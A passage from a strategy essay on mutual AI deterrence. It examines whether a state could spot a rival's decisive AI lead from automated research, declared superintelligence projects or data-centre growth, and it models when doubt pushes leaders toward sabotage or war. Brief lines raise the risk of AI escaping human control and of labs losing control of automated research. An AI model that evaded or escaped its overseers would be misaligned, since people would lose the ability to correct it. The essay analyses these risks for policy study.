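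Records of how much code a company writes have a similar weakness, though they would seem more objective. Kwa tried to infer the speed-up at Anthropic, but notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on work that AI cannot speed up, and that every project needs both. Even instant coding would then only double the number of projects they could finish. If they produced eight times as much code, either the assumption would be wrong or much of the code would be adding little. The spy would need to know which, and could not tell from the code alone.

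The trailing state might learn from stolen records that AI chose 90% of a rival laboratory's experiments last month, but the records could not show whether the next model would speed research up again or run into a bottleneck. To judge the threat, the state would also have to compare the rival's pace with that of its own laboratories, whose managers might be just as unsure of their figures.

A foreign intelligence service could start losing its sources at Anthropic just as the company announces that it has reached its threshold for automated AI research, when those sources would matter most. Anthropic's policy ties that threshold to "moonshot" security projects, meant to protect the company against the world's best-resourced attackers. The company also plans to gather the logs of all critical AI development in one place so that AI can search them for problems. Those logs would be an excellent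 target for spies, which gives Anthropic another reason to guard them closely. Anthropic would be carrying out a published safety plan, but Hendrycks and Khoja count the hardening of a project among the signs of a belligerent rival.

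## What declared projects and new data centres reveal

Governments announce AI programs in speeches and official documents, and companies build data centres that anyone with recent satellite pictures can find. A trailing state can track both far more easily than research, even when its rival's laboratories keep spies out of their records. But it would learn mostly about the rival's ambitions and budgets, which are poor guides to how close the rival is to a disabling advantage.

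### The proposal for an AI Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission listed an AGI program first among the 32 recommendations in its November 2024 report. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the commission wanted Congress to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It also wanted the Pentagon to help prioritize the project. The commission stressed partnerships with private companies but offered no specific plan for investment.

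The recommendation was not binding, because the commission only advises Congress. Still, Axios (2025) described the commission's annual report as a roadmap for legislators and reported broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. An analyst in Beijing therefore had some reason to take the idea seriously.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat the proposal as an example of how to provoke an attack. They imagine the US government using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to send AI chips to a compound in the American desert, where top researchers would work with the stated goal of building superintelligence. The compound would be "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack", and a large fraction of its staff would have to be Chinese nationals. China would have reason not to wait, because the project might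 succeed or the Americans might lose control of what they built.

One outcome they sketch is an especially strong argument against using a declaration as a trigger. The American project pulls ahead of China and keeps control of its automated research, but it produces neither superintelligence nor a decisive weapon. The balance of power barely changes, yet Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. A Chinese attack would have risked war to stop a project that was going to fail anyway.

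Hendrycks and colleagues also changed the proposal slightly, describing a plan to build superintelligence when the commission had asked for AGI. The commission's definition of AGI is so demanding that the difference may not matter much. But if American writers can blur the two terms when discussing an American document, foreign officials reading a translation could too.

### What the "Super Intelligence Force" is for

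Several US government announcements since 2024 have sounded like a Manhattan Project for AI but were not one. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission's purpose was to speed up scientific research with AI, using the data and computers of government laboratories, not to build AGI.

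The announcement with the most alarming name was Trump's "AI Force". On September 19, 2026, he wrote on social media that he was forming it "much like I did Space Force", which is a branch of the US military. But the purpose he gave was closer to policing. *'Only High I.Q. individuals need apply!' Trump announces 'AI Force'* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that the new body would look for bad uses of AI, with the help of the existing criminal and civil justice system.

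By October 4 it had become the "Super Intelligence Force". Five days earlier, Trump had signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of a new era. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton...* (2026), the force will coordinate the government's AI work so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members ABC News lists are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump's announcement did not give them a laboratory,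 chips or a system to build.

An analyst who knew only the name, the intelligence chief in charge and the comparison with Space Force might report that the United States had started a military superintelligence program. The membership list would suggest a policy committee, because it includes a consumer protection regulator, which a weapons program would be unlikely to need.

Chinese state media seem to have read it the second way. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) covered the news in one neutral sentence. *特朗普宣布组建“超级智能工作组”* (卢, 2026), on the state portal China.com.cn, translated "Force" as *gongzuozu*, or "working group", although the usual Chinese name for the US Space Force ends with a word for army.

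Chinese officials do not appear to have responded publicly to the Force itself. Reporters had already asked them about the term "super intelligence", which appeared in the American account of Xi's visit. A foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China respected the American choice of term and that the two sides could talk further as the technology developed, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The scholar Jiang Yuhao was more critical, but of American economic policy, and did not express military alarm. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarises Jiang's complaint that a new name does nothing about AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry.

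Public calm does not show what Chinese intelligence officers told their leaders in private. But the episode illustrates how badly a trigger based on words would work. ChinaTechNews reports that the September order gave regulators 60 days to define "Super Intelligence", so the government had adopted the term before deciding what it meant. If Beijing had promised in advance to act against any declared American superintelligence project, Washington might have crossed that line just by changing the words it used.

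In June 2026 a presidential memo directed national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Though less dramatic, the memo probably deserved more of Beijing's attention than the Force's announced mandate, because it connects private laboratories to the security services more directly. However, a government worried only about theft would also take these steps.

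### Why a declaration reveals so little about capability

A declaration can be evidence of a rival's intent, which a satellite picture or a stolen benchmark score cannot. The more likely it is that others without that intent would make the same declaration, the less it should change a government's mind.

Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a rival's project will produce a disabling advantage. Then its leaders announce that they are building superintelligence. If 80% of dangerous projects would make such an announcement and only 20% of harmless ones would, the analysts should raise their estimate to

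(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

If 80% of harmless projects would announce the same goal, the estimate stays at 10%. If dangerous projects tend to keep quiet and only 40% of them would announce it, the estimate should fall to about 5%.

The AI industry looks more like the second case than the first. Arnold wrote in AI Frontiers in 2025 that all the major American laboratories had named AGI or superintelligence as their goal. China's leading laboratories tended to use the language of the country's national strategy, which aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves wrote that powerful corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". Later in 2025, Meta brought its AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired Alexandr Wang, who had co-written the MAIM proposal, to lead it.

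These companies have good commercial reasons to announce ambitious goals, which attract investors and researchers whether or not the company knows how to reach them. If an announced goal were enough to justify sabotage, China could have sabotaged most of the American AI industry years ago, and the United States could have cited China's 2017 AI development plan to justify sabotaging Chinese projects.

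The third case, in which dangerous projects are kept secret, has a precedent in the original Manhattan Project. The United States did not tell Germany or the Soviet Union in 1942 that it meant to build an atomic bomb. The threat of sabotage would give governments another reason for secrecy. A trailing state that waited for a declaration could therefore miss the project it most feared.

A government's actions after a declaration are more informative than the declaration itself. The desert compound would require the government to issue legal orders to chipmakers, divert chips from paying customers and move well-known researchers out of their companies. Each step would cost money and be hard to explain as publicity. These steps would show that the government was serious, but not that its researchers knew how to build what it had asked for.

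### What an outsider can see of a data centre

Compute has the opposite strengths. A company can announce superintelligence without spending anything, but it cannot build a data centre with a press release.

Satellite pictures show a large data centre from the day diggers clear the ground, and later show the halls going up and the cooling equipment arriving. The site needs a substation and often new power lines or gas turbines, and in the United States public planning and utility records cover much of this. Quarterly accounts show roughly how much the big American companies spend on buildings and equipment, and chipmakers' accounts show how much they sell. An American analyst studying China has less evidence, because Chinese planning records are harder to get and smuggled chips do not appear in anyone's accounts.

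A state could hide a data centre underground, but this would be slow and expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be even harder. A state in a hurry would therefore have strong reasons to build above ground.

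None of this shows what the chips are doing. A company may use the same hall to train a new model in March, answer customers' questions in April and run experiments in May. Power use might offer a hint, since customer demand falls outside working hours while a training run continues. But a company can remove that difference by running research when customer demand is low.

The change that matters most to a trailing state, a rival's switch to fully automated research, may require no construction. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate such research with an AI that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher and is copied 10,000 times. A company that already serves millions of people might free the chips for those copies by turning some customers away, and its building, power lines and cooling towers would look the same as before.

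*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, compares mutual observation of AI projects to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. This could work because missile bases can be recognised from the air, but nothing visible from above shows what a data centre is being used for.

A site's location also reveals little about its purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a national superintelligence project to look like a huge installation in an empty desert. But they also advise states to build ordinary large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. A company might choose a remote site because land and electricity are cheap there.

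### Expansion as ordinary business

A trigger based on compute would have to distinguish an abnormal expansion from normal growth, which is already enormous. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

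Hendrycks and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project consumed 0.4% of US economic output. The four companies' $740 billion is more than 2% of an economy of roughly $30 trillion. The comparison is rough, because some of the money goes to sites abroad and some pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Even so, these commercial companies are probably spending several times the Manhattan Project's share of the economy. They report the spending to their shareholders every quarter.

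Spending on this scale would make a secret government project hard to detect. A $20 billion project would be less than 3% of the four companies' total, and their spending plans often change by more than that during a year. An intelligence service would struggle to find the project in the accounts, and satellite images would show one more large building among many.

Growth in spending would be no better as a trigger. If a trailing state had decided in 2025 to treat an 80% annual rise as a sign of a bid for dominance, the plans for 2026 would have met that test. The companies had a simpler explanation, that customers wanted more AI than they could supply and no company wanted to lose business to the others. The new data centres could still pose a threat, since chips bought to serve customers can later run research, but a government that attacked because of them would be reacting to an investment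 boom.

### Capability without much compute

A trailing state that knew exactly how much compute its rival had could still misjudge how capable the rival's AI was. The best-known example is the American experience with DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek's R1 model cost considerably less than the leading American systems and needed much less infrastructure, and its developers gave much of the credit to better algorithms. Arnold recounts that R1 shocked financial markets, and he quotes an article in The Cipher Brief which inferred from officials' surprise that the intelligence agencies had not looked closely enough at the company to give a warning.

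Analysts who ranked laboratories by their chips would have ranked DeepSeek too low, but the company still needed computing power to find its cheaper training method. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1, put the cost of training at under $6 million, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments.

Copying rivals' models is another way to make up for a shortage of chips. In a joint report on Chinese AI models in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report argues for tougher measures against China, so the committee had a motive to stress copying. If its conclusion is even partly right, a count of China's chips would understate what Chinese companies can do as long as they can learn from American models.

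More recent evidence comes from the leading side. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He added that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so some of the year's most capable models may have fallen below it.

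Reaching that number does not take an especially large data centre. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assumed for their draft treaty, 10,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. With cooling and networking, they might draw around 15 megawatts, while the largest new AI sites are designed for a gigawatt or more. A frontier training run could therefore use less than 2% of such a site's power, and no outside observer would notice it.

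*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be large enough to be dangerous. The same concern applies to proposals to use compute as a red line. A reply there pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more. That is correct, but it would do little to reassure a trailing state, which would not know whether the next dangerous model would be one of the large ones.

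Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits his other findings, because researchers discover better algorithms by running many experiments, and the final training run may be only a small part of a laboratory's computing. A company with ten times as many chips can test more ideas at once.

That makes total compute a better guide to a rival's long-term prospects than the size of any single training run. It also suggests that compute is more useful for ruling threats out than for confirming them. Rivals can be fairly confident that a country with few advanced chips and no way to get more will not soon pull far ahead, but if a country has millions of chips, they learn only that it could run a great deal of research.

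Kaplan's article also reports pretraining loss, which tracks progress more closely than compute does. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before developers teach it to solve problems and work as an assistant. In late November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published his company's figures and suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. They would cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures and a list of drawbacks to using loss, including that it leaves out everything a model learns in later stages.

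The charts included three models that Anthropic had not released, dated August, September and November 2026. Within hours, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 featured the three models in a headline and reported that the November model was clearly ahead of anything Anthropic had on sale (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Chinese analysts could learn this from a web page but not from satellite images, however many they had. They depended on Anthropic choosing to publish the charts, and they would have to trust the company's figures.

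### How the three triggers compare

Declared projects and new data centres are easier to see than automated research, but they are further from the danger and have more innocent explanations for a government to rule out. They therefore cannot make up for the weaknesses of automated research as a trigger.

| Possible trigger | Does it come early enough? | Can an outsider see it? | Is it hard to mistake for something harmless? | Would other governments accept it as grounds for action? |
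|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Uncertain. Forecasts leave anything from no warning time to more than two years | Barely. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative | Partly. It is close to the danger, but it has no clear starting point and faster progress can have other causes | Doubtful. Many governments fear it, but their public appeals call for talks and safeguards |
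| Declared superintelligence project | Often, perhaps by years, but a secret project would give no notice | Yes, if the government announces it | No. Companies routinely announce the same goal, and a "Super Intelligence Force" can be a policy committee | Unlikely for words alone. Orders that diverted chips to a national program would make a stronger case |
| Sudden expansion of compute | Usually, by a year or more for new buildings, but not if a company turns existing chips to research | Partly. Buildings, power supplies and spending are visible, but the use of the chips is not | No. Very large expansion is normal business, and a frontier training run may need only a small part of one site | Unlikely, unless the rival had signed a treaty that limited its compute |

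## Whether doubt makes leaders strike sooner or wait

None of the three triggers is likely to give a trailing state strong evidence, so its leaders would have to decide whether to attack based on weak evidence. They could still choose to attack despite their doubt, because a government that fears total defeat may find even a one-in-six chance of it intolerable. A simple calculation shows how the same report could lead one government to wait and another to attack.

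### How sure a government needs to be

Suppose an attack would cost the trailing state C, counting retaliation, diplomatic damage and everything else that follows. If the threat is real, the attack works with probability s and averts a loss of D. If the threat is not real, the attack costs just as much and achieves nothing. When the probability of a real threat is p, the attack averts an expected loss of p × s × D. It pays only if that is more than C, which means

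p > C ÷ (s × D).

Say the state's analysts start with a 5% chance that a rival's project will soon produce a disabling advantage. Their spies then obtain laboratory logs of a kind that 80% of dangerous projects and 20% of harmless ones would produce. The probability rises to

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

Suppose an attack has an even chance of working and sets the attacker back 30 units either way. A government that expects to lose 100 units if its rival pulls ahead, perhaps in trade and influence, should attack only if it is at least 60% sure that the rival will do so. If the logs make it only 17% sure, it should not attack. A government that expects to lose its independence might put the loss at 400 units. It needs to be only 15% sure, so the same logs would justify an attack.

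The two governments agree about the logs, the chance of success and the consequences of attacking. They disagree only about how bad it would be to lose, and more intelligence would not resolve that. The units are arbitrary, and no real government could estimate the numbers with confidence. Still, the formula shows why leaders who expect superintelligence to end their state's existence might act on evidence that others would consider weak.

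### False alarms and missed warnings

An attack can be worthwhile by this calculation even when the rival's project is probably harmless. If a government examined a rival's project on 1,000 occasions, a 5% rate would mean 50 dangerous projects and 950 harmless ones. Suppose the logs looked alarming in 40 of the dangerous cases and 190 of the harmless ones. If the government attacked whenever the logs looked alarming, about five in six of its attacks would hit harmless projects, and it would still miss ten dangerous ones.

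Leaders could wait for a stronger signal, such as an intercepted order to let AI start training runs without approval. Suppose 40% of dangerous projects and only 2% of harmless ones would produce this signal.

| Signal the government requires | Attacks on dangerous projects | False alarms | Missed warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming logs | 40 | 190 | 10 |
| Intercepted order | 20 | 19 | 30 |

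The stricter rule removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but triples the missed warnings. The looser rule leads to 191 more attacks, which add 5,730 units of losses. Twenty of those attacks are on dangerous projects, and half of the 20 succeed. If the feared loss is 400 units, these successes prevent 4,000 units of losses, so the stricter rule is better. If the feared loss is 1,000, they prevent 10,000, so the looser rule is better. The table only illustrates the odds on a single occasion, since no two countries could survive 190 mistaken attacks on each other.

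Leaders would also struggle to learn from a false alarm, because attacking a harmless project destroys much of the evidence that it was harmless. They could go on believing they had prevented a disaster. If they missed a real threat, they would certainly find out, though perhaps too late to do anything about it.

### The value of waiting

A government can also put off the decision. Suppose conclusive evidence will arrive within three months. If the government waits, it will attack only if the threat proves real, but there is some probability q that its rival will be beyond the reach of an attack by then.

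For the government that fears a loss of 400, attacking now is worth 0.174 × 200 − 30, or about 4.8 units. Waiting is worth (1 − q) × 0.174 × (200 − 30), or about 29.6 × (1 − q), so waiting is better unless q is more than about 84%. Even a government that needs to be only 15% sure to justify attacking should usually wait if it expects to know the truth soon.

Its patience runs out quickly as the evidence or the fear grows.

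| Chance that the threat is real | Feared loss | Attack now only if the chance of the window closing exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 400 | 84% |
| 17% | 1,000 | 30% |
| 50% | 400 | 18% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 6% |

The weakest assumption here is that conclusive evidence will arrive. Even with the company's help, METR could only narrow its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up to between 1.3 and 3. If another three months of spying would leave analysts about as uncertain as before, a government gains almost nothing by waiting for the results. Leaders have much more reason to wait when they expect their doubt to shrink, but they may well expect doubt about AI to last.

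### The rival's fear of being attacked

The calculation so far has left out what the rival might do. It changes once it includes Arnold's spiral, in which each side considers attacking because it expects the other to attack.

Suppose the trailing state sees a 20% chance that its rival will strike first during the three months, doing it 100 units of harm, and believes that its own attack would remove this danger. Waiting now carries an extra expected loss of 20 units. For the government that fears a loss of 400, a 16% chance of the window closing is now enough to justify an immediate attack, down from 84%, even though it has learned nothing new about the rival's AI.

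Game theory suits this problem better than a formula for one decision-maker, because each side's best move depends on the other's. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as two-player games. When Root adds risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems, the players may find reasons to cooperate. Interaction therefore need not end in attack, but a government that considers only its own odds could miss both the danger and the chance to cooperate.

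The formula also considers only one kind of attack, when a state could choose a much smaller one. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that an attacker would lose very little by some kinds of attack on AI projects, so a poor chance of success would not discourage it. If a state would lose 2 units by launching a covert cyberattack with a 5% chance of averting a loss of 400, the attack is worthwhile whenever the threat is more than 10% likely. That threshold is lower than the 15% for the larger attack, even though the cyberattack will almost certainly fail. Weak evidence might therefore lead to steady minor sabotage long before it led to war, and that sabotage could be misread.

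Finally, an attack may change the threat it was meant to stop. A rival with a harmless project might respond to sabotage by starting a secret one.

### What leaders believe about AI

Both p and D in the formula are beliefs, so Mueller's warning about mistaken fears applies to them. He reasons that an AI race leads to war only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and they then decide that force is a good idea. Leaders could also ignore a real danger because they think it is hype.

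Burdette and Demelash built a framework of variables that raise or lower the pressure for preventive war, and applied it to three ways a race for AGI might lead to one. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state seems more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same result.

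This is surprising at first, because most of the debate is about what a trailing state might do. Doubt could explain part of the difference. Before anyone has AGI, a government that wants to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast of what the technology will do. Once a state has AGI, it can see what its systems can do and may be able to use them in an attack. It would know better what it stood to lose and have a better chance of success. If its rival were a few months behind, it would also have to act before the rival caught up.

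The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not try to preserve by attacking the Soviet bomb program. But its early arsenal was small, and it did not know that the first Soviet test was so close. A state with a monopoly on AGI might know much more about its rival.

The newsletter Import AI describes a trap for people who work on AI policy. If they convince leaders that AI will change the world, the leaders may become more willing to attack, but if they keep quiet, the leaders will be unprepared. Import AI notes that most people would immediately say leaders should know, but does not think this settles the matter. The effect probably depends a great deal on what leaders hear. A briefing that predicts total victory for the winner makes them fear a greater loss, while one that explains how little anyone can infer from a doubled research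 speed makes them less confident in the evidence.

Abecassis of MIRI thinks that deep uncertainty could lead leaders either to wait or to strike sooner. Governments, like people, often avoid gambles they do not understand, so a cautious leader might hold back even if attacking looked good on average. But uncertainty may also lead leaders to assume the worst, that the rival is hostile, nearly finished and certain to win. He adds that domestic politics, a leader's personality or a sense of impending crisis could lead a government to take risks that outsiders would consider irrational.

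In April 2025 he asked why states were restricting exports but not yet threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects. Leaders may have weighed the uncertainty and chosen to wait. Or they may not have thought about superintelligence yet, in which case their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do once they had.

### Whether a fast race is safer than a slow one

If doubt is dangerous, its duration matters. In the collection that Sarah Kreps and colleagues wrote for RAND, Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how long doubt lasts.

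Kreps starts from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. When a government cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is meant for defence or attack, it assumes the worst, and fighting soon can seem better than facing a stronger enemy later. Her precedent is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She fears that AI will bring another such period and wants it to be short.

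Her argument depends on governments being able to follow the race. She assumes that they could see indicators such as test results and the scale of training, even if companies kept their designs secret. She also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstanding, for example by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Most of that help would come after the ambiguous period she is worried about. Earlier systems can add to the confusion, as happened when an analyst used a language model to write the misleading report about the Chinese ship.

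Brundage thinks a fast race would leave leaders no time to resolve their doubts. He says the Cold War reached a rough balance only after strategists had spent years developing ideas such as mutual assured destruction and governments had invested heavily in diplomacy and talks between their militaries. AI could transform the situation in weeks or months. A state that thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons might feel an overwhelming need to strike first, "even with incomplete information". He expects leaders making the earlier calculation to believe that the window for a strike is closing.

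Brundage also describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can step in. No leader would weigh any evidence in such a war. Mueller sets this possibility aside because he finds strong historical support for the view that wars do not start by accident. But that history comes almost entirely from wars in which people made the decisions.

Part of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Suppose a slow race lasts 20 years and carries a 3% risk of a mistaken attack each year, for a total risk of 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. A fast race that lasts two years is safer as long as its yearly risk stays below about 26%. In this example, Brundage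 is right if haste makes leaders more than roughly nine times as likely to attack by mistake in a given year, and Kreps is right if it doesn't.

Nobody knows those yearly risks. But Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in late 2026 as they had a year earlier, so governments may get a fast race whether or not it is safer than a slow one. They do not yet have the openness that Kreps's argument requires.

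### Nuclear weapons as a reason to wait

Nuclear weapons give a trailing state two reasons to hold back. Attacking a leading state that has them is more dangerous, and if the trailing state has them too, they limit how much it can lose.

James Fearon, also writing in the Kreps and colleagues collection, concentrates on how much a nuclear-armed state could lose. To cancel that state's deterrent, AGI would have to enable either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform exactly as planned in an operation nobody could rehearse. A defence would have to stop missiles that changed course at random, distinguish them from decoys, and find any bombs the enemy had smuggled in beforehand. Fearon does not see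 how even a superintelligent system could give its owner a confident prediction that either plan would succeed.

He compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, and a weaker state can outbid a stronger one that cares less about the result. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard for the United States to overthrow its government.

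Chinese leaders who trusted their own weapons to protect them in this way would have less to fear from waiting. If this trust halved the loss they feared from 400 units to 200, they would need to be 30% sure of the threat instead of 15%, and the alarming logs would no longer be enough. If they also thought an attack carried a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange in which they would lose 1,000 units, the expected loss from attacking would rise by 50 units, and they would need to be 80% sure. No evidence discussed so far would reliably make them that confident.

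Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely but sees more risk in an intense crisis, when each side may fear that the other will go first. If AI made a first strike look more feasible, states would rush to protect their weapons, which could also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues add that even a baseless fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to act in a crisis. A government could also be confident of winning a war because it did not know that a cyberattack had compromised its systems.

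They are also less sure than Fearon that people can judge the limits of superintelligence. They cite the scholars Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that it would have powers traditionally attributed to gods. On this view, strategists who ask whether it could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon accepts that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear strategy would then be anyone's main concern. His case is strong against attacks that engineers can describe, but it will do less to reassure a leader who believes that superintelligence could find one nobody has thought of.

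### Copying, disbelief and the chance that an attack would fail

A trailing state may also wait because it expects to catch up. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, believing it could put the technology to better use. It would then want to copy American research, and an attack would damage the laboratories it was copying from.

Delaney thinks this is plausible if progress is fairly slow, or if China can keep stealing models well into a period of automated research. The Americans might then never get far enough ahead to disable anyone. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on, and China has fewer of them. The strategy also depends on American security staying poor. If laboratories shut Chinese spies out, China would lose both its access to new models and its best source of evidence, and each loss would make waiting less attractive.

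American strategists have considered copying too. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Its author, Jacob Stokes, also thinks the United States should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China makes a surprise breakthrough, including strikes before it reaches AGI. The same government could therefore prepare both to copy its rival's technology and to bomb its data centres, and choose between them under pressure.

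Disbelief in superintelligence may prevent more attacks on rival AI projects than any strategy does. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. That complacency would keep them from attacking a rival, but also from guarding against an AI that escapes human control. Disbelief is also unreliable protection against an attack, because a single convincing demonstration could end it, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

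Rendall and colleagues also consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's program. They cite the American response to Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 as a precedent for risking nuclear war to stop a decisive advantage. American leaders had photographs of the missile sites, but a leader who took a similar risk over an AI laboratory would probably lack such clear evidence.

War might first break out over something else, such as Taiwan. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Once war had begun, leaders who had been unwilling to attack an American data centre on weak evidence might do so with hardly any, because they would already be in the war that such an attack risked starting. Delaney similarly argues that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish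 if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

### One analyst's estimates

Delaney's three estimates of how China and the United States would behave (70%, 60% and 60%) imply about a 25% chance that sabotage works as MAIM's defenders expect, and they also imply odds for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
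| China expects it but does not attack effectively | 28% |
| China attacks effectively and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down | 17% |

In the last row, which is the most worrying, sabotage leads to American restraint in three cases for every two in which it leads to a confrontation that neither side has agreed to end.

Delaney gives reasons to doubt each step. He expects China to become much better informed about AI, but thinks its establishment may still find it hard to take talk of total dominance seriously. He also expects officials to find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin the sabotage. American voters do not much want global supremacy and would be keen to avoid nuclear war, but hawks in Washington could portray any compromise as weakness.

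These estimates are one person's judgements. Lowering each by ten points would reduce the chance that sabotage works to 15%, and raising each by ten points would increase it to 39%. Delaney also recognises that the steps are not independent. China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back, so the last row may be too high. It would be too low if China tended to mistake American resolve for bluster.

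Delaney's 42% chance of an effective attack is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war, because he counts cyberattacks and hired saboteurs, and most of those attacks would fall well short of war. Together, their work suggests that leaders in doubt are more likely to try something small and deniable than to keep the peace or launch a missile strike.

### What players do in exercises

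No government has publicly faced this decision, so researchers have asked people to act it out. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants played senior officials advising the American president. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next round, a leading American company asked the government for help after crossing a performance threshold that it said was AGI. The players had to assess what the news meant for national security and recommend a response.

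Players first had to judge whether the technical claims were true, but their beliefs about the stakes divided them most. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first were more willing to consider measures that could help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about losing to China than about AI itself wanted to slow China down or speed America up, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

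The players' advice depended on how long they thought they had, which depended on what each meant by "AGI". The more aggressive recommendations would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. This is troubling because the officials who were most afraid would also skip the reviews that might expose a false alarm.

The results fit the formula fairly well. Predd and colleagues gave every group the same scenario, and the players reached different conclusions because they disagreed about the size of the loss and the time left to prevent it. But "aggressive" action included far more than attacks, and much of the discussion was about investing in American companies, relaxing energy rules and giving laboratories access to government data.

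Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play technology firms and governments, such as the United States and China. According to its developers, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the developers have grown more concerned about this over time. They also found that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the world less stable.

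Abecassis saw something similar in two tabletop exercises. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, but both sides kept making progress more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls this "obviously a limited sample". If he is right, the chance of decisive success is well below the 50% assumed earlier, and a large attack is correspondingly harder to justify.

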